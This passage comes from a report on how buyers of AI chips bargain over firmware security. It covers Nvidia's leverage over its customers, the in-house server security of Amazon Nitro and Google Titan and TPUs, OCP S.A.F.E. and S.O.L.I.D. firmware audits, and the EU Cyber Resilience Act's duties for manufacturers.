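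A court judgment on a patent claim establishes who infringed and how much they owe, but after a theft of model weights, Nvidia and the customer could argue for years over whether the thief came in through Nvidia's firmware or through a server the customer had failed to patch. Nvidia could also face claims from thousands of customers over a single flaw. It would probably want a high price for promising to cover such losses, even from a customer it was eager to keep.

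No customer has said publicly that it can read the source code of Nvidia's firmware. One or more of the largest customers may have this access under a confidentiality agreement, since chipmakers sometimes grant it to important customers.

Larger buyers also seem more likely to get advance notice of flaws, at least informally. The researchers who found GPUBreach told Google, Microsoft and Amazon about it as well as Nvidia, and nobody appears to have told smaller cloud companies.

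### Reports that customers feared losing supply

A buyer may not ask for better terms if it thinks it could lose chips by asking. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that some customers worried about this. Jonathan Ross, who then ran the rival chipmaker Groq, told the paper that many of the companies he met would deny the meeting if Nvidia heard about it, because they feared that their orders would arrive late. As a competitor, Ross had a reason to emphasise the problem, and he has since joined Nvidia under a licensing deal. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said that the company allocated chips fairly.

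In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that US Justice Department officials were concerned that Nvidia penalised customers who did not buy AI chips exclusively from it. Nvidia replied that customers could choose whatever suited them best, and that it had not received a subpoena.

These are only reports, and no regulator has publicly established that Nvidia punished a customer in this way. But Nvidia's August report says that competition authorities in the EU, the US, the UK, China and South Korea have requested information about its sales, its agreements with customers and its "efforts to allocate supply". The French authority is asking whether gaming GPUs and data-centre GPUs are separate kinds of product, which would affect how it measures Nvidia's market power. Nvidia had not set aside any money for the lawsuits it describes in the report, and it expected other inquiries to have no material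 effect on its results.

The fear does not have to be justified to matter. In the bargaining example, the buyer was 2.5 better off with Nvidia's chip than with its alternative, and 3 better off if it also got the audit right. If p is the chance that asking will cost it the chip altogether, it should ask only if

(1 − p) × 3 > 2.5,

so only if p is less than one in six. The audit right adds little compared with the chip itself, so even a small worry may be enough to keep the buyer quiet. An antitrust ruling against such retaliation could therefore help buyers get better security terms, even if it did not mention security.

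### Nvidia's dependence on large customers

Nvidia depends heavily on a few customers. Three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027, or 44% together. Nvidia doesn't name them, and they may be manufacturers that assemble servers for others. It also says that some end customers each account for 10% or more of revenue.

The biggest end users are the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud and internet data centres. They accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

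Nvidia is becoming somewhat less dependent on hyperscalers. Its data-centre revenue from other customers almost tripled in a year, and secwatch.observer's growth rates imply that the hyperscalers' share fell from about 69% to 56%. The real change is probably smaller, because hyperscalers also rent capacity from smaller clouds that Nvidia counts among those other customers.

The August report shows that important customers can get generous terms. Some customers with good credit pay later than usual under large agreements. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for data centres in Ohio that OpenAI will rent for 20 years. In exchange, the site will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions.

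Customers with this much influence could presumably get an audit right too. Either they have one and have kept it confidential, or they used their influence to get money and chips instead. The Ohio agreement may weaken OpenAI's bargaining position later, because OpenAI will find it harder to threaten to buy another company's chips for a site that has to use Nvidia's.

### Nvidia's own reasons to invest in security

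Nvidia has a reputation to protect because it sells to the same companies every year and researchers keep finding and publishing flaws in its products. Akerlof's used-car seller, by contrast, may never meet the buyer again. A scandal that cost Nvidia 1% of one quarter's sales would reduce its gross profit by about $870 million, which would pay for many code reviews. The shortage weakens this incentive because another customer would buy many of the chips that the first one refused.

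Confidential computing gives Nvidia a more direct reason to keep its products secure. The feature helps it sell GPUs to banks, hospitals and governments that might otherwise keep their data off rented servers, but these customers would have little use for it if they stopped trusting Nvidia's attestation reports. Nvidia has also invested $99 billion in other companies, including AI developers, so a serious theft from one of them could reduce the value of its holdings.

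Nvidia seems to spend money on security, since its own staff found several of the flaws it disclosed in 2026. But the fixed keys in its management software and its slow response to GPUBreach suggest the effort is uneven. Nvidia's incentives appear strong enough for it to fund a capable security team, but not for it to open its firmware to outsiders.

### Which buyers have leverage

| Buyer | What it can threaten | Likely leverage over security terms |
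|---|---|---|
| Google and Amazon | To use more of the accelerators they design | Strong |
| Microsoft, Meta and Oracle | To move very large orders to other chips over time | Considerable |
| The largest AI developers | To rent TPUs or other chips instead | Considerable, unless they have agreed to use only Nvidia's |
| Server makers such as Dell | Little, because their customers ask for Nvidia's GPUs | Limited |
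| Smaller GPU clouds | Little, because some depend on Nvidia for credit as well as chips | Weak |
| Hospitals, universities and most companies | To buy nothing | Almost none |
| Governments of large markets | To restrict sales to a whole country | Strong, but costly to use |

The smaller GPU clouds are in an especially weak position. Nvidia has guaranteed some of their leases and has promised to rent up to $36 billion of their computing capacity if they can't find other customers for it. A company that relies on Nvidia like this is unlikely to insist on reading Nvidia's firmware. Nvidia also plans to require such companies outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, which suggests that Nvidia sets the security terms.

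China's government imposed a ban on bundling that no single Chinese customer could have obtained. Nvidia has also been unable to make Chinese buyers pay any of the 25% US tariff on the H200. But the government restricted H200 purchases so tightly that they made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026.

A small buyer has a little more choice than the table shows, because it can rent instead of buying. A hospital that needs eight GPUs can compare cloud providers and ask each one how quickly it installs firmware updates, whether it passes attestation reports on to customers, and whether it turns on error correction. Cloud providers compete for such customers, so the hospital is more likely to get an answer from them than from Nvidia.

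## Google and Amazon: buyers who design their own hardware

Google and Amazon design some of their own hardware, which partly frees them from having to bargain with vendors. They can read the firmware of those parts, fix it without waiting for a supplier, and sign it with their own keys. Their customers can't do any of this, and both companies still buy Nvidia GPUs in large numbers.

### Amazon's Nitro cards

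In older cloud servers, a privileged management system handled networking and storage for customers' virtual machines and ran on the same CPUs as they did. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, launched the Nitro System in 2017 to move that work onto separate cards with their own processors. Annapurna Labs, a chip designer that Amazon bought in 2015, designs the cards, and Amazon's engineers write the firmware.

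AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes how the cards control the rest of the server. The main card, the Nitro Controller, is the server's root of trust. When the server starts, a security chip on the motherboard holds the CPUs and the BMC in reset while the Controller checks its own firmware, beginning with code in read-only memory. If anything has changed, the Controller can't decrypt the data it needs to continue, and the server goes out of service. Otherwise, the Controller checks the firmware of the motherboard and the BMC, lets them start, and loads the hypervisor from its own encrypted drive.

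Other Nitro cards connect virtual machines to the network and to storage, and encrypt the data on the way. The keys are in plaintext only in the cards' memory. The security chip also controls access to the motherboard's flash memory, so a customer who rents a whole server cannot leave altered firmware for the next customer.

The BMC has a private connection to the Nitro cards, and the Controller is the server's only link to Amazon's management network. This should make a flaw like the one in MegaRAC much harder to exploit, because an intruder elsewhere in the data centre could not send the BMC a web request directly.

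Amazon signs new firmware for its Nitro cards and installs it while customers' virtual machines keep running. It can replace the hypervisor in the same way. This lets Amazon fix a card without waiting for a server maker or scheduling a server restart.

### Why nobody can log in

Amazon's staff cannot log in to a Nitro server because it has no login software. The hypervisor has no shell, no network stack and no general-purpose file system. To do maintenance, an engineer sends the Controller one of a limited set of commands, and the Controller checks the engineer's authorisation and logs the request. None of the commands can read customer data, according to Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*. Nitro components normally send messages only in reply to ones in a defined format, so an unexpected outgoing message should set off an alarm,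 as AWS's *Passive communications design* explains.

This protects well against a dishonest employee or a stolen password, but less well against Amazon as a company, which could sign a hypervisor with a new command that copies memory.

Amazon has since added a mathematical proof for part of the hypervisor. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) describes a small component that controls all access to virtual machines' memory. The proof shows that no unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data through the operations it covers, whatever the input. It also rules out buffer overflows in the code it covers, the kind of mistake that went unnoticed in EDK II for 18 years. A computer has checked the proof, which is 330,000 lines long according to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026).

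The proof assumes that the hardware and compiler work correctly, and so far it covers only the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. The component is available on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 CPUs. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, which would be more than Nvidia offers for its firmware.

### What NCC Group reviewed

Amazon hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review Nitro's design in late 2022 and early 2023. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, examined seven of Amazon's claims, including that no employee can log in to a server, that no management command can reach customer data, and that servers run only signed software. They concluded that the design fully supported all seven.

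The reviewers interviewed Nitro engineers, read design documents and viewed the engineers' shared screens, but did no hands-on testing. Amazon kept its internal documents on its own system and allowed no copies. The review excluded the hypervisor, the cards, their firmware and physical security. Redford and Kuan wrote that they could not confirm that the finished product matched the design.

They could therefore have noticed a management command that copied customer data, but not a buffer overflow in a card's firmware. A programming mistake can defeat a sound design, as it did in Juniper's firewalls.

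Wilson, an Amazon vice-president, says in his slides that the review "affirmed all Nitro System security claims". His statement is fair for the seven claims about the design, but a customer could easily think it also covers the firmware.

Amazon applies its no-access rule to accelerators too. According to AWSInsider (2024), Amazon said that year that no employee could reach data that customers send to a GPU or to Trainium, its own AI chip. On a GPU server, though, the data still goes to a chip that runs Nvidia's firmware. Nitro can keep Amazon's staff away from that chip but can't fix a flaw in it.

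### Google's Titan chip

Google designed its first root-of-trust chip, Titan, in 2014. It installs Titan in servers, network equipment and other devices, where it may guard a CPU, a BMC or an accelerator. According to Google's *Titan hardware chip*, Titan sits between the processor and the flash chip that holds the processor's boot firmware. At start-up, Titan keeps the processor in reset while it tests its own memory and checks its own firmware. It then checks the signature on the processor's firmware and releases the processor only if the signature is valid. Titan also checks the signature on new firmware before anyone can write it to the flash.

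A Google server also needs a credential to do useful work on the company's network, and its operating system can use the credential only if measurements taken during start-up match Google's policy. Google can revoke old firmware, which stops an attacker from reinstalling a genuine version with a known flaw.

An outside company assembles and tests the Titan chips, so Google has tried to limit how much it must trust that company. In a secure room with no people in it, each chip generates its own secret and burns it into the chip's fuses. The machine that supervises the process collects only a matching public key, not the secret, and Google later uses that key to recognise the chip. Nvidia, by comparison, puts the private key into each GPU.

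Because Titan is a separate chip, someone with access to the motherboard can tamper with the wiring between it and the flash. Google's answer is to build a root of trust into the processor itself, using the open design Caliptra. In describing its wider security architecture, Google lists CPUs, GPUs and TPUs as places for Caliptra. It also says there that it plans for threats including firmware altered by a manufacturer or in transit. When Google uses another company's server design, it routes management traffic through its own processor to avoid relying on that company's login code.

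These checks confirm that a server runs the firmware Google approved, but Google did not write the firmware for parts that come from Nvidia or AMD.

Microsoft has similar hardware, though it has relied more on designs it shares with other companies. Its Azure Boost system moves networking and storage work off the host, much as Nitro does, and it founded the Caliptra project in 2022 with Google, AMD and Nvidia. It also designs its own AI accelerators, called Maia.

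### What is public about TPU security

Google has published less about the security of the TPU itself. The best account concerns Private AI Compute, which processes private data from people's phones on TPUs. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the sixth generation of TPUs was the first to have a "hardened" platform for this purpose. Nobody can open a shell on the platform, and a server gets the credentials for handling user data only after attestation. But Google checks the attestation against internal reference values. It publishes hashes of the application programs in a ledger that outsiders can see.

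NCC Group also reviewed this service. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work. An architecture review that included the TPU platform took 21 of those days. The detailed reviews covered other components, such as the encryption library and the relay that hides users' internet addresses. The most notable flaws were low-risk or hard to exploit.

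The reviewers found strong protection against individual insiders and concluded that user data should stay safe "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" otherwise. The hardware has to work on unencrypted data, so its designer could always add a hidden way to extract that data. Existing methods for computing on encrypted data can handle only simple tasks, and AI models need millions to billions of times more computation.

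### The first confidential TPU

Google announced the TPU 8tx, a TPU system for confidential computing, on 9 November 2026 (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). It uses AMD CPUs, and AMD calls it the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, the system checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to a virtual machine's protected memory. Important security details remain unpublished.

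Google makes its own CPU, Axion, but may have chosen AMD because its existing confidential services run on AMD and Intel CPUs. The choice could help customers, since a second company, AMD, presumably supplies the evidence about the virtual machine. According to AMD, Google's security experts have also reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor in depth. No Nvidia customer has publicly reported that kind of access.

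Some customers will be able to put the 8tx in their own data centres. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs Google Cloud's AI infrastructure, has argued that the technology reduces the risk from people with physical access, even in someone else's building. That claim needs more evidence, because AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, the physical attack on its CPUs' memory. A company that puts its model weights on an 8tx in another firm's building should ask Google how the system deals with this attack.

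### What Google and Amazon still depend on

Neither company makes its own chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. Google also shares the design work. Broadcom worked on the training chip in Google's eighth TPU generation and MediaTek on the inference chip, according to Wccftech's *Google Bets On The Agentic AI Era With Its AI Hypercomputer* (2026). *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon* (Hart, 2026) reports that Google made a deal with Marvell in August 2026 to design more custom chips for TPU systems.

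A design partner typically turns the customer's logic into a physical layout and supplies ready-made circuits, such as those for fast links. The partner or the factory could in principle add a hidden circuit, which Google would struggle to find among billions of transistors. There is no public sign that either has done this.

Google's first Axion CPU, Amazon's Graviton4 and Nvidia's Grace all use the same core, licensed from the British company Arm, so a flaw in that core could affect all three companies. The high-bandwidth memory in AI accelerators comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

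Nvidia remains the largest dependency for Google and Amazon. Both still spend a considerable part of their capital budgets on its products, according to Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026). Google offers Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks alongside its own TPUs. When Apple extended its private AI service to Google's cloud, the two companies based it on Intel and Nvidia confidential computing as well as Titan, according to Google.

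### What changes for a tenant

A tenant who moves from an Nvidia GPU to a cloud provider's in-house chip has to trust the provider's firmware instead of Nvidia's.

| Where the work runs | Who controls the accelerator's firmware | What the tenant can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU in confidential mode | Nvidia | Attestation from Nvidia and from the CPU's maker |
| Nvidia GPU on a Nitro server | Nvidia | Nvidia's firmware; Amazon's no-access promise and the review of Nitro's design |
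| Trainium on a Nitro server | Amazon | Amazon's promise and the review of Nitro's design |
| TPU in Private AI Compute | Google | Google's published hashes and NCC Group's review |
| TPU 8tx | Google | Attestation, probably from both Google and AMD |

Moving to Trainium increases the risk for a tenant whose main worry is the cloud provider, because the company that operates the server then also controls the accelerator. If the tenant already trusts Amazon with everything else, the move removes one company from the trusted computing base. According to Wilson, Amazon has written its limits on staff access into its service terms. This gives customers a contractual promise about security, whereas Nvidia's standard CUDA licence provides the software "as is".

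In-house hardware gets less outside scrutiny too. Researchers can buy or rent an Nvidia GPU and attack it, as the GPUBreach and GPUThor teams did. Until recently they could only rent a TPU or a Trainium chip, so they could not probe one in a laboratory. The lack of well-known attacks on these chips is therefore weak evidence that they are safer.

### TPUs outside Google, and chips from AI developers

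TPUs are becoming easier to get. Ghoshal (2026) reported in July, in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, that Google had begun selling them for customers' own sites. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported that some were running in Meta's data centres by October. Oracle plans to rent them out from 2027. Morgan Stanley expects direct TPU sales of $84 billion that year, according to 정 (2026) in *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다*. Nvidia's data-centre business took in more than that in the quarter to October 2026 alone.

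The largest AI developers are also spreading their orders across suppliers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, estimates that about $400 billion of Anthropic's roughly $800 billion in computing commitments is linked to TPUs, although the filing doesn't give the TPU share of its Google Cloud contract. OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs, even though Nvidia's chief executive wrote in August that OpenAI had committed to spending about $600 billion on Nvidia servers by 2030.

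These orders make a threat to leave Nvidia more credible, which could help buyers negotiate security terms as well as prices. But a company that buys TPUs still depends on a vendor for firmware, and that vendor may be a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, would depend on Google, which makes Gemini.

A developer can avoid that by designing its own chip. OpenAI is developing one with Broadcom, called Jalapeno, and the plan in October was to deploy it by the end of 2026. Anthropic has released few details of its own project, but Huxiu reports that SK Hynix has been in talks to supply the memory.

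### What designing a chip costs

Reuters reported in February 2025, citing industry sources, that one version of a large AI chip could cost $500 million to design, and that the software and other parts around it could double the cost to about $1 billion.

A buyer can recover this money by avoiding Nvidia's profit margin. Huxiu puts the price of a top Nvidia accelerator at about $30,000 and the margin at 75%, so Nvidia makes about $22,500 on each. The number of chips a buyer needs to break even is

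design cost ÷ saving per chip.

If the buyer saved the full $22,500 per chip, it would need about 44,000 chips to recover its investment. Half that saving is a more reasonable guess, because design partners and manufacturers also want a profit and an in-house chip may be slower. The buyer would then need about 89,000 chips, which would have cost $2.7 billion from Nvidia. It would also have to repeat the investment for each new generation, and Nvidia updates its designs almost every year.

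Perhaps 10 to 20 companies worldwide buy on that scale, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and some large Chinese companies. A company that needed only 1,000 accelerators would pay $1 million per chip for the design alone.

A root of trust should be much cheaper to design, because a chip like Titan is only a small microcontroller. Smaller companies can also start from the public designs of OpenTitan or Caliptra. They would still need a server maker willing to build the chip into its motherboards, and Nvidia would still write the GPU's firmware.

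## Shared audits and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Most buyers can't design their own chips, and few could persuade a vendor on their own to share its source code. Two newer arrangements offer buyers some protection as a group. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, runs a programme in which a vendor pays for one outside review of its firmware and can publish a summary for all its customers. The European Union has passed the Cyber Resilience Act, which will oblige companies that sell connected products in the EU to keep fixing security flaws in those products.

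### Why cloud companies wanted a shared audit

Large cloud companies commissioned firmware audits before 2023. A former security chief of Microsoft's cloud group recalled in an article for the security company IOActive (2023) that every device needed a security assessment before Azure could deploy it. Other cloud companies made similar demands, so a vendor might go through several overlapping audits of one product. Dark Reading's *OCP Launches SAFE to Standardize Firmware Audits* notes that only some customers saw the results. According to the Open Compute Project, auditors also tended to examine a device once, when it was new, without checking later versions of its firmware.

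Microsoft and Google worked with OCP on a replacement, the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme (S.A.F.E.), which began in October 2023. Under S.A.F.E., the vendor shows its source code to one reviewer, which keeps the code confidential. This makes an audit more acceptable to a vendor that fears leaks, because the vendor doesn't have to show the code to customers such as Google that design competing chips.

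### A review from threat model to report

Under the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), a vendor can start a review on its own or at a customer's request. Either way, the vendor chooses and hires the reviewer and negotiates the scope of the review with them.

The reviewer starts with a threat model, a document that sets out what the device must protect, who might attack it and which interfaces an attacker could reach. If the vendor doesn't have one, the reviewer writes it. The vendor also hands over circuit diagrams and internal design documents, and makes its engineers available for questions (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025, *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*). The review then follows one or more of three scopes, each including the previous one.

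| Scope | What the reviewer examines | Example in an AI server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The source code of the device's read-only start-up code and its firmware | How a network card checks commands from a tenant |
| 2 | The boundaries between parts of the device, and its attestation and encrypted links | How a GPU exchanges data with a confidential virtual machine |
| 3 | Resistance to physical attack | Whether someone could extract a GPU's identity key |

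In Scope 1, reviewers look for hard-coded keys, missing input checks, leftover debugging access and ways around secure boot. Some of the flaws Nvidia disclosed in 2026, including the buffer overflows in its network cards, were of these kinds. Reviewers also describe sensitive functions, such as remote updates and remote commands. Such a description would have been useful in the dispute over the H20, although China's regulator might not have trusted a reviewer that Nvidia had hired.

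Kondziela and colleagues, of NCC Group, give examples from the other two scopes. In one device, they found unclear boundaries between the main system and a new secure area, so an attacker in one could exploit the other. In another, they tried to make the main chip skip secure boot's firmware checks by disturbing the chip electrically or by similar means, and soon concluded that such an attack was plausible.

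The vendor then works on the problems, and the reviewer tests the fixes. The reviewer gives the vendor a detailed report, which normally stays confidential, and also writes a short-form report for publication if the vendor asks for one. A vendor can keep an unfavorable result private, and IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments* tells potential clients that publishing is their decision.

### Why there is no pass or fail

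Certification schemes such as Common Criteria check a product against a fixed list of requirements, whereas S.A.F.E. reviewers mostly read code and use their judgement. Their short-form report lists each vulnerability with a severity score and a brief summary, and the buyer decides whether any that remain are acceptable. A reviewer can refuse to issue a report if the vendor withheld too much information.

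The OCP S.A.F.E. logo means that a review took place, but a buyer has to read the report to learn what the reviewer found. The programme's labels can give buyers a different impression. According to the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*, reviewed products may carry the logo and the word "approved". The storage company Virtium goes further and advertises one of its drives as "OCP S.A.F.E. Certified".

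An OCP committee decides which companies may carry out reviews. It gives most weight to sample reports, because they show whether a company can find vulnerabilities and explain why others are unlikely to exist. New reviewers serve a one-year probation, and later approvals last from one to three years. A vendor may not control its own reviewer, and a company with ties to a seller of exploits can't become a reviewer. OCP can suspend a reviewer for a serious mistake, such as endorsing firmware with hard-coded credentials.

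These rules make it harder for a vendor to find a lenient reviewer. But the vendor still chooses from the approved companies and decides whether to hire the same one again.

### How a report identifies the firmware

The reviewer signs the short-form report, which includes the firmware's version number and hash. According to IOActive, the report uses CoRIM, the format Nvidia uses for the reference values of its network cards. An operator's software could therefore check a device against both the report and the vendor's reference values. A match with the reference values would show that the firmware was genuine, and a match with the hash in the report would show that someone outside the vendor had reviewed that exact version. Intel planned to demonstrate this combination at OCP's 2023 summit.

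The hash does not prove that the vendor built the firmware from the source code that the reviewer read. British inspectors had this problem with Huawei's equipment. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) includes the vendor's build system in Scope 1, which should help, but only a reproducible build would prove that the firmware came from that source code.

A vendor may also leave a flaw out of the public report, typically for up to 90 days, if the flaw will take a long time to fix. Microsoft's launch announcement, *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), describes the reports as "unredacted", but that is true only after any such embargo has ended. In the meantime, the vendor can tell its cloud customers about the flaw under a confidentiality agreement, so a small buyer may know less than a hyperscaler about the same firmware.

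### Which firmware has been reviewed

OCP keeps the published reports in a public repository, with folders for each vendor, year and product. The table below covers reviews that vendors, reviewers or Microsoft have announced. There may be more, since a vendor can publish a report without announcing it.

| Vendor | Firmware | Type of product | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | MI300X (prototype report) | GPU | 2023 |
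| SK hynix | PE9010 | Solid-state drive | 2023 |
| Caliptra project | Start-up code and firmware | Root of trust | 2023 |
| AMI | Aptio Community Edition | Server boot firmware | 2024 |
| AMI | MegaRAC Community Edition | BMC | 2024 |
| Virtium | StorFly-HS | Solid-state drive | Unclear |

StorageNewsletter reports that the test company Keysight also reviewed an SK hynix drive. The announced reviews include one GPU and one BMC product, but no network card or DPU, and nothing from Nvidia. Nvidia may have commissioned reviews and shared the results privately with large customers, but that would not help a company that buys a single server.

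AMD's MI300X, a competitor to the H100, shows why buyers need to read these reports carefully. AMD was one of the first companies to prototype a published short-form report, and in 2025 it said it used S.A.F.E. reviewers to check its hardware and firmware. But Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) warned of three flaws in the MI300X's management controller, including one of high severity. Another let an attacker who already had privileges crash management services by putting special characters in a command.

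Scope 1 reviewers are supposed to look for missing input checks like this one. The reviewer may have overlooked the mistake, AMD and the reviewer may have left the management controller out of the scope, or AMD may have introduced the mistake in a later version. To find out, a buyer would need the scope document and the hash of the reviewed firmware.

The names of AMI's products could mislead a buyer too. The report on MegaRAC Community Edition, an open-source version, dates from December 2024. Three months later, Eclypsium published the login flaw in the MegaRAC firmware of several server makers. A buyer who knew only that "MegaRAC" had a published review could have thought the review covered those servers. The Aptio review also covered a specific version, the one for AMD's Genoa server CPUs, according to the report file names in AMI (2025).

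### Microsoft's rule for start-up code

Microsoft has made S.A.F.E. reviews compulsory for option ROMs, the small programs that many cards carry and the server's CPUs run during start-up. Secure boot normally requires a trusted signature on an option ROM, and most card makers get theirs from Microsoft. Since 20 October 2025, these makers have needed a Scope 1 review at least once a year, according to *Microsoft UEFI Signing Requirements* (kevintremblay, 2021), which Microsoft has since updated. They also need a new review if the code changes substantially or someone discovers a vulnerability.

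Card makers can hardly refuse, so buyers of every size benefit from Microsoft's leverage. But the rule covers only the option ROM, not the firmware on a network card's own processors, where the ConnectX flaws were. Microsoft also doesn't say that vendors have to publish the reports.

### The S.O.L.I.D. requirements

S.A.F.E. sets no minimum standard for the product itself. In January 2026 OCP added one, called S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices). *Requirements* (Hummel, 2026) sets out what vendors should provide. Several of the requirements address problems buyers have already had.

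| Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Publish a S.A.F.E. short-form report | Customers can't tell what reviewers found |
| Supply a list of software components with every production release | Owners did not know that their servers contained EDK II |
| Prevent the device from running older firmware | An intruder can reinstall a genuine version with a known flaw |
| Let customers update a CPU's microcode without the server maker | An OEM can delay a fix by months |
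| Give each device its own factory password, if it has one | One stolen password works on every device |

The list varies by product type. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, accelerators must meet additional requirements for memory and roots of trust, and network cards must support encryption of network traffic.

Hummel also recommends, but does not require, that a device check two signatures on its firmware, one from the vendor and one from the customer. This would change the balance of power between them more than anything else in the document. An operator could then block firmware that a thief had signed with Nvidia's key, or that Nvidia had signed on a government's orders. The operator would still need a way to recognise such firmware, and a small buyer might not want to manage a signing key.

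S.O.L.I.D.'s weakness is that vendors declare their own compliance. Tetrel's *Open Compute Project* explains that reviewers check these declarations, but IOActive says it lists any gaps in the confidential report, not the public one. (IOActive now calls the list "OCP S.A.F.E. Product Requirements", apparently a new name for S.O.L.I.D.) Products with vulnerabilities can also qualify, because each buyer decides case by case whether a flaw matters for its purposes. A cloud company can easily reject a solid-state drive and buy another brand, but it will probably be more forgiving with an Nvidia GPU that its customers are waiting for.

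### What Caliptra opens

S.O.L.I.D. names Caliptra as the preferred root of trust for servers and switches. Chip makers can build Caliptra into a larger chip, and anyone can read its circuit design and firmware.

Caliptra holds a secret unique to each chip and derives the chip's identity from it. At start-up, it checks and measures its own firmware in stages. It also stores measurements of the chip's other firmware and signs a report of them on request. In the first generation of the design, the chip maker's own code could send Caliptra a hash of firmware without sending the firmware. If that code was closed, the buyer had to trust that the hash was right. Later versions of Caliptra can load and check more of the chip's firmware themselves.

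The rest of the chip can remain closed. A GPU with Caliptra could use open code to show which management firmware it had loaded, but the buyer still might not be able to read that firmware. An open circuit design also doesn't prove that the factory made the chip to match it.

NCC Group's 2023 review of Caliptra is the best public example of what a S.A.F.E. review can find. The reviewers examined how the code handled keys in memory and how well it resisted exploits and physical interference. NCC Group reports finding 26 vulnerabilities, which the developers addressed before publication. Some of the industry's most capable companies wrote Caliptra, which is small and designed for security. A GPU's firmware is much larger and fewer outsiders have read it, so it probably contains many more mistakes.

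A company's role in the Caliptra project does not show that a particular chip contains Caliptra. For instance, Microsoft called SK hynix a "key adopter" in 2023 but did not say which SK hynix drives had it. Chip makers need an audit of their version to use the Caliptra trademark, so a buyer can ask whether a particular chip has passed one.

### How quickly an audit becomes outdated

A report covers one version of the firmware, which the vendor may replace within weeks. S.A.F.E. therefore expects a review of every production release. To keep the cost down, reviewers look only at what has changed and how the changes affect the rest of the firmware. IOActive expects a follow-up to need 75% to 90% less code review than the first assessment.

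Even so, a year of follow-up reviews can take more work than the first review. If the first review of the code took 100 days, each follow-up would take 10 to 25. A vendor that released firmware every month would need 11 follow-ups in the first year, or 110 to 275 more days of work. A vendor with twenty products might well review only some of its releases.

AI may reduce that cost. According to IOActive, OCP will require AI-assisted review alongside human experts from 1 January 2027. AI found the EDK II flaw after human reviewers had missed it, which is a good argument for the change.

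When a fix is urgent, an operator who waits for the review leaves a known flaw open. Installing the fix at once means running code that no outsider has checked, but for a serious flaw that is usually the smaller risk.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every EU country. Its duties take effect in stages.

| Date | What applies |
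|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the organisations that will assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | All other duties, including secure design, security updates and component lists |

Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) gives the last two dates. The European Commission confirmed in July 2026 guidance that the reporting duty covers products of any age, even those the manufacturer no longer supports. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the other duties generally apply only to products sold from December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies an older one. The relevant date is when the individual item first goes on the market, so an H100 sold in 2026 will normally stay outside those duties, while a new H100 first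 sold in 2028 would be covered.

From December 2027, manufacturers will have to fix vulnerabilities "without delay" and normally provide security updates free of charge. They will have to do so for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Nvidia patches a long-term release of its network-card firmware for three years, so one such release would not be enough to cover a card.

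After releasing a fix, the manufacturer must also publish information about the flaw, but it can wait until users have had a chance to update if publishing earlier would be too risky. This requirement could have shortened the time operators had safe ConnectX firmware without knowing it fixed a critical flaw.

Two further duties concern shared code like EDK II. The first is to take care when building other people's components into a product. If the manufacturer finds a flaw in a component, it must tell whoever maintains it and share any fix it has written. The second is to keep a list of the product's software components, known as a software bill of materials (SBOM). The list only has to include the top level of components, and the manufacturer can keep it from customers as long as the authorities can see it, so a server's owner may still not learn from it that the server contains EDK II.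 S.O.L.I.D. is stricter because it requires the vendor to deliver the list.

### Reports within 24 hours

According to the guide *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a manufacturer that learns of an attack on one of its products must send an early warning within 24 hours, a main notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It sends these through the *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, which is run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also inform affected users.

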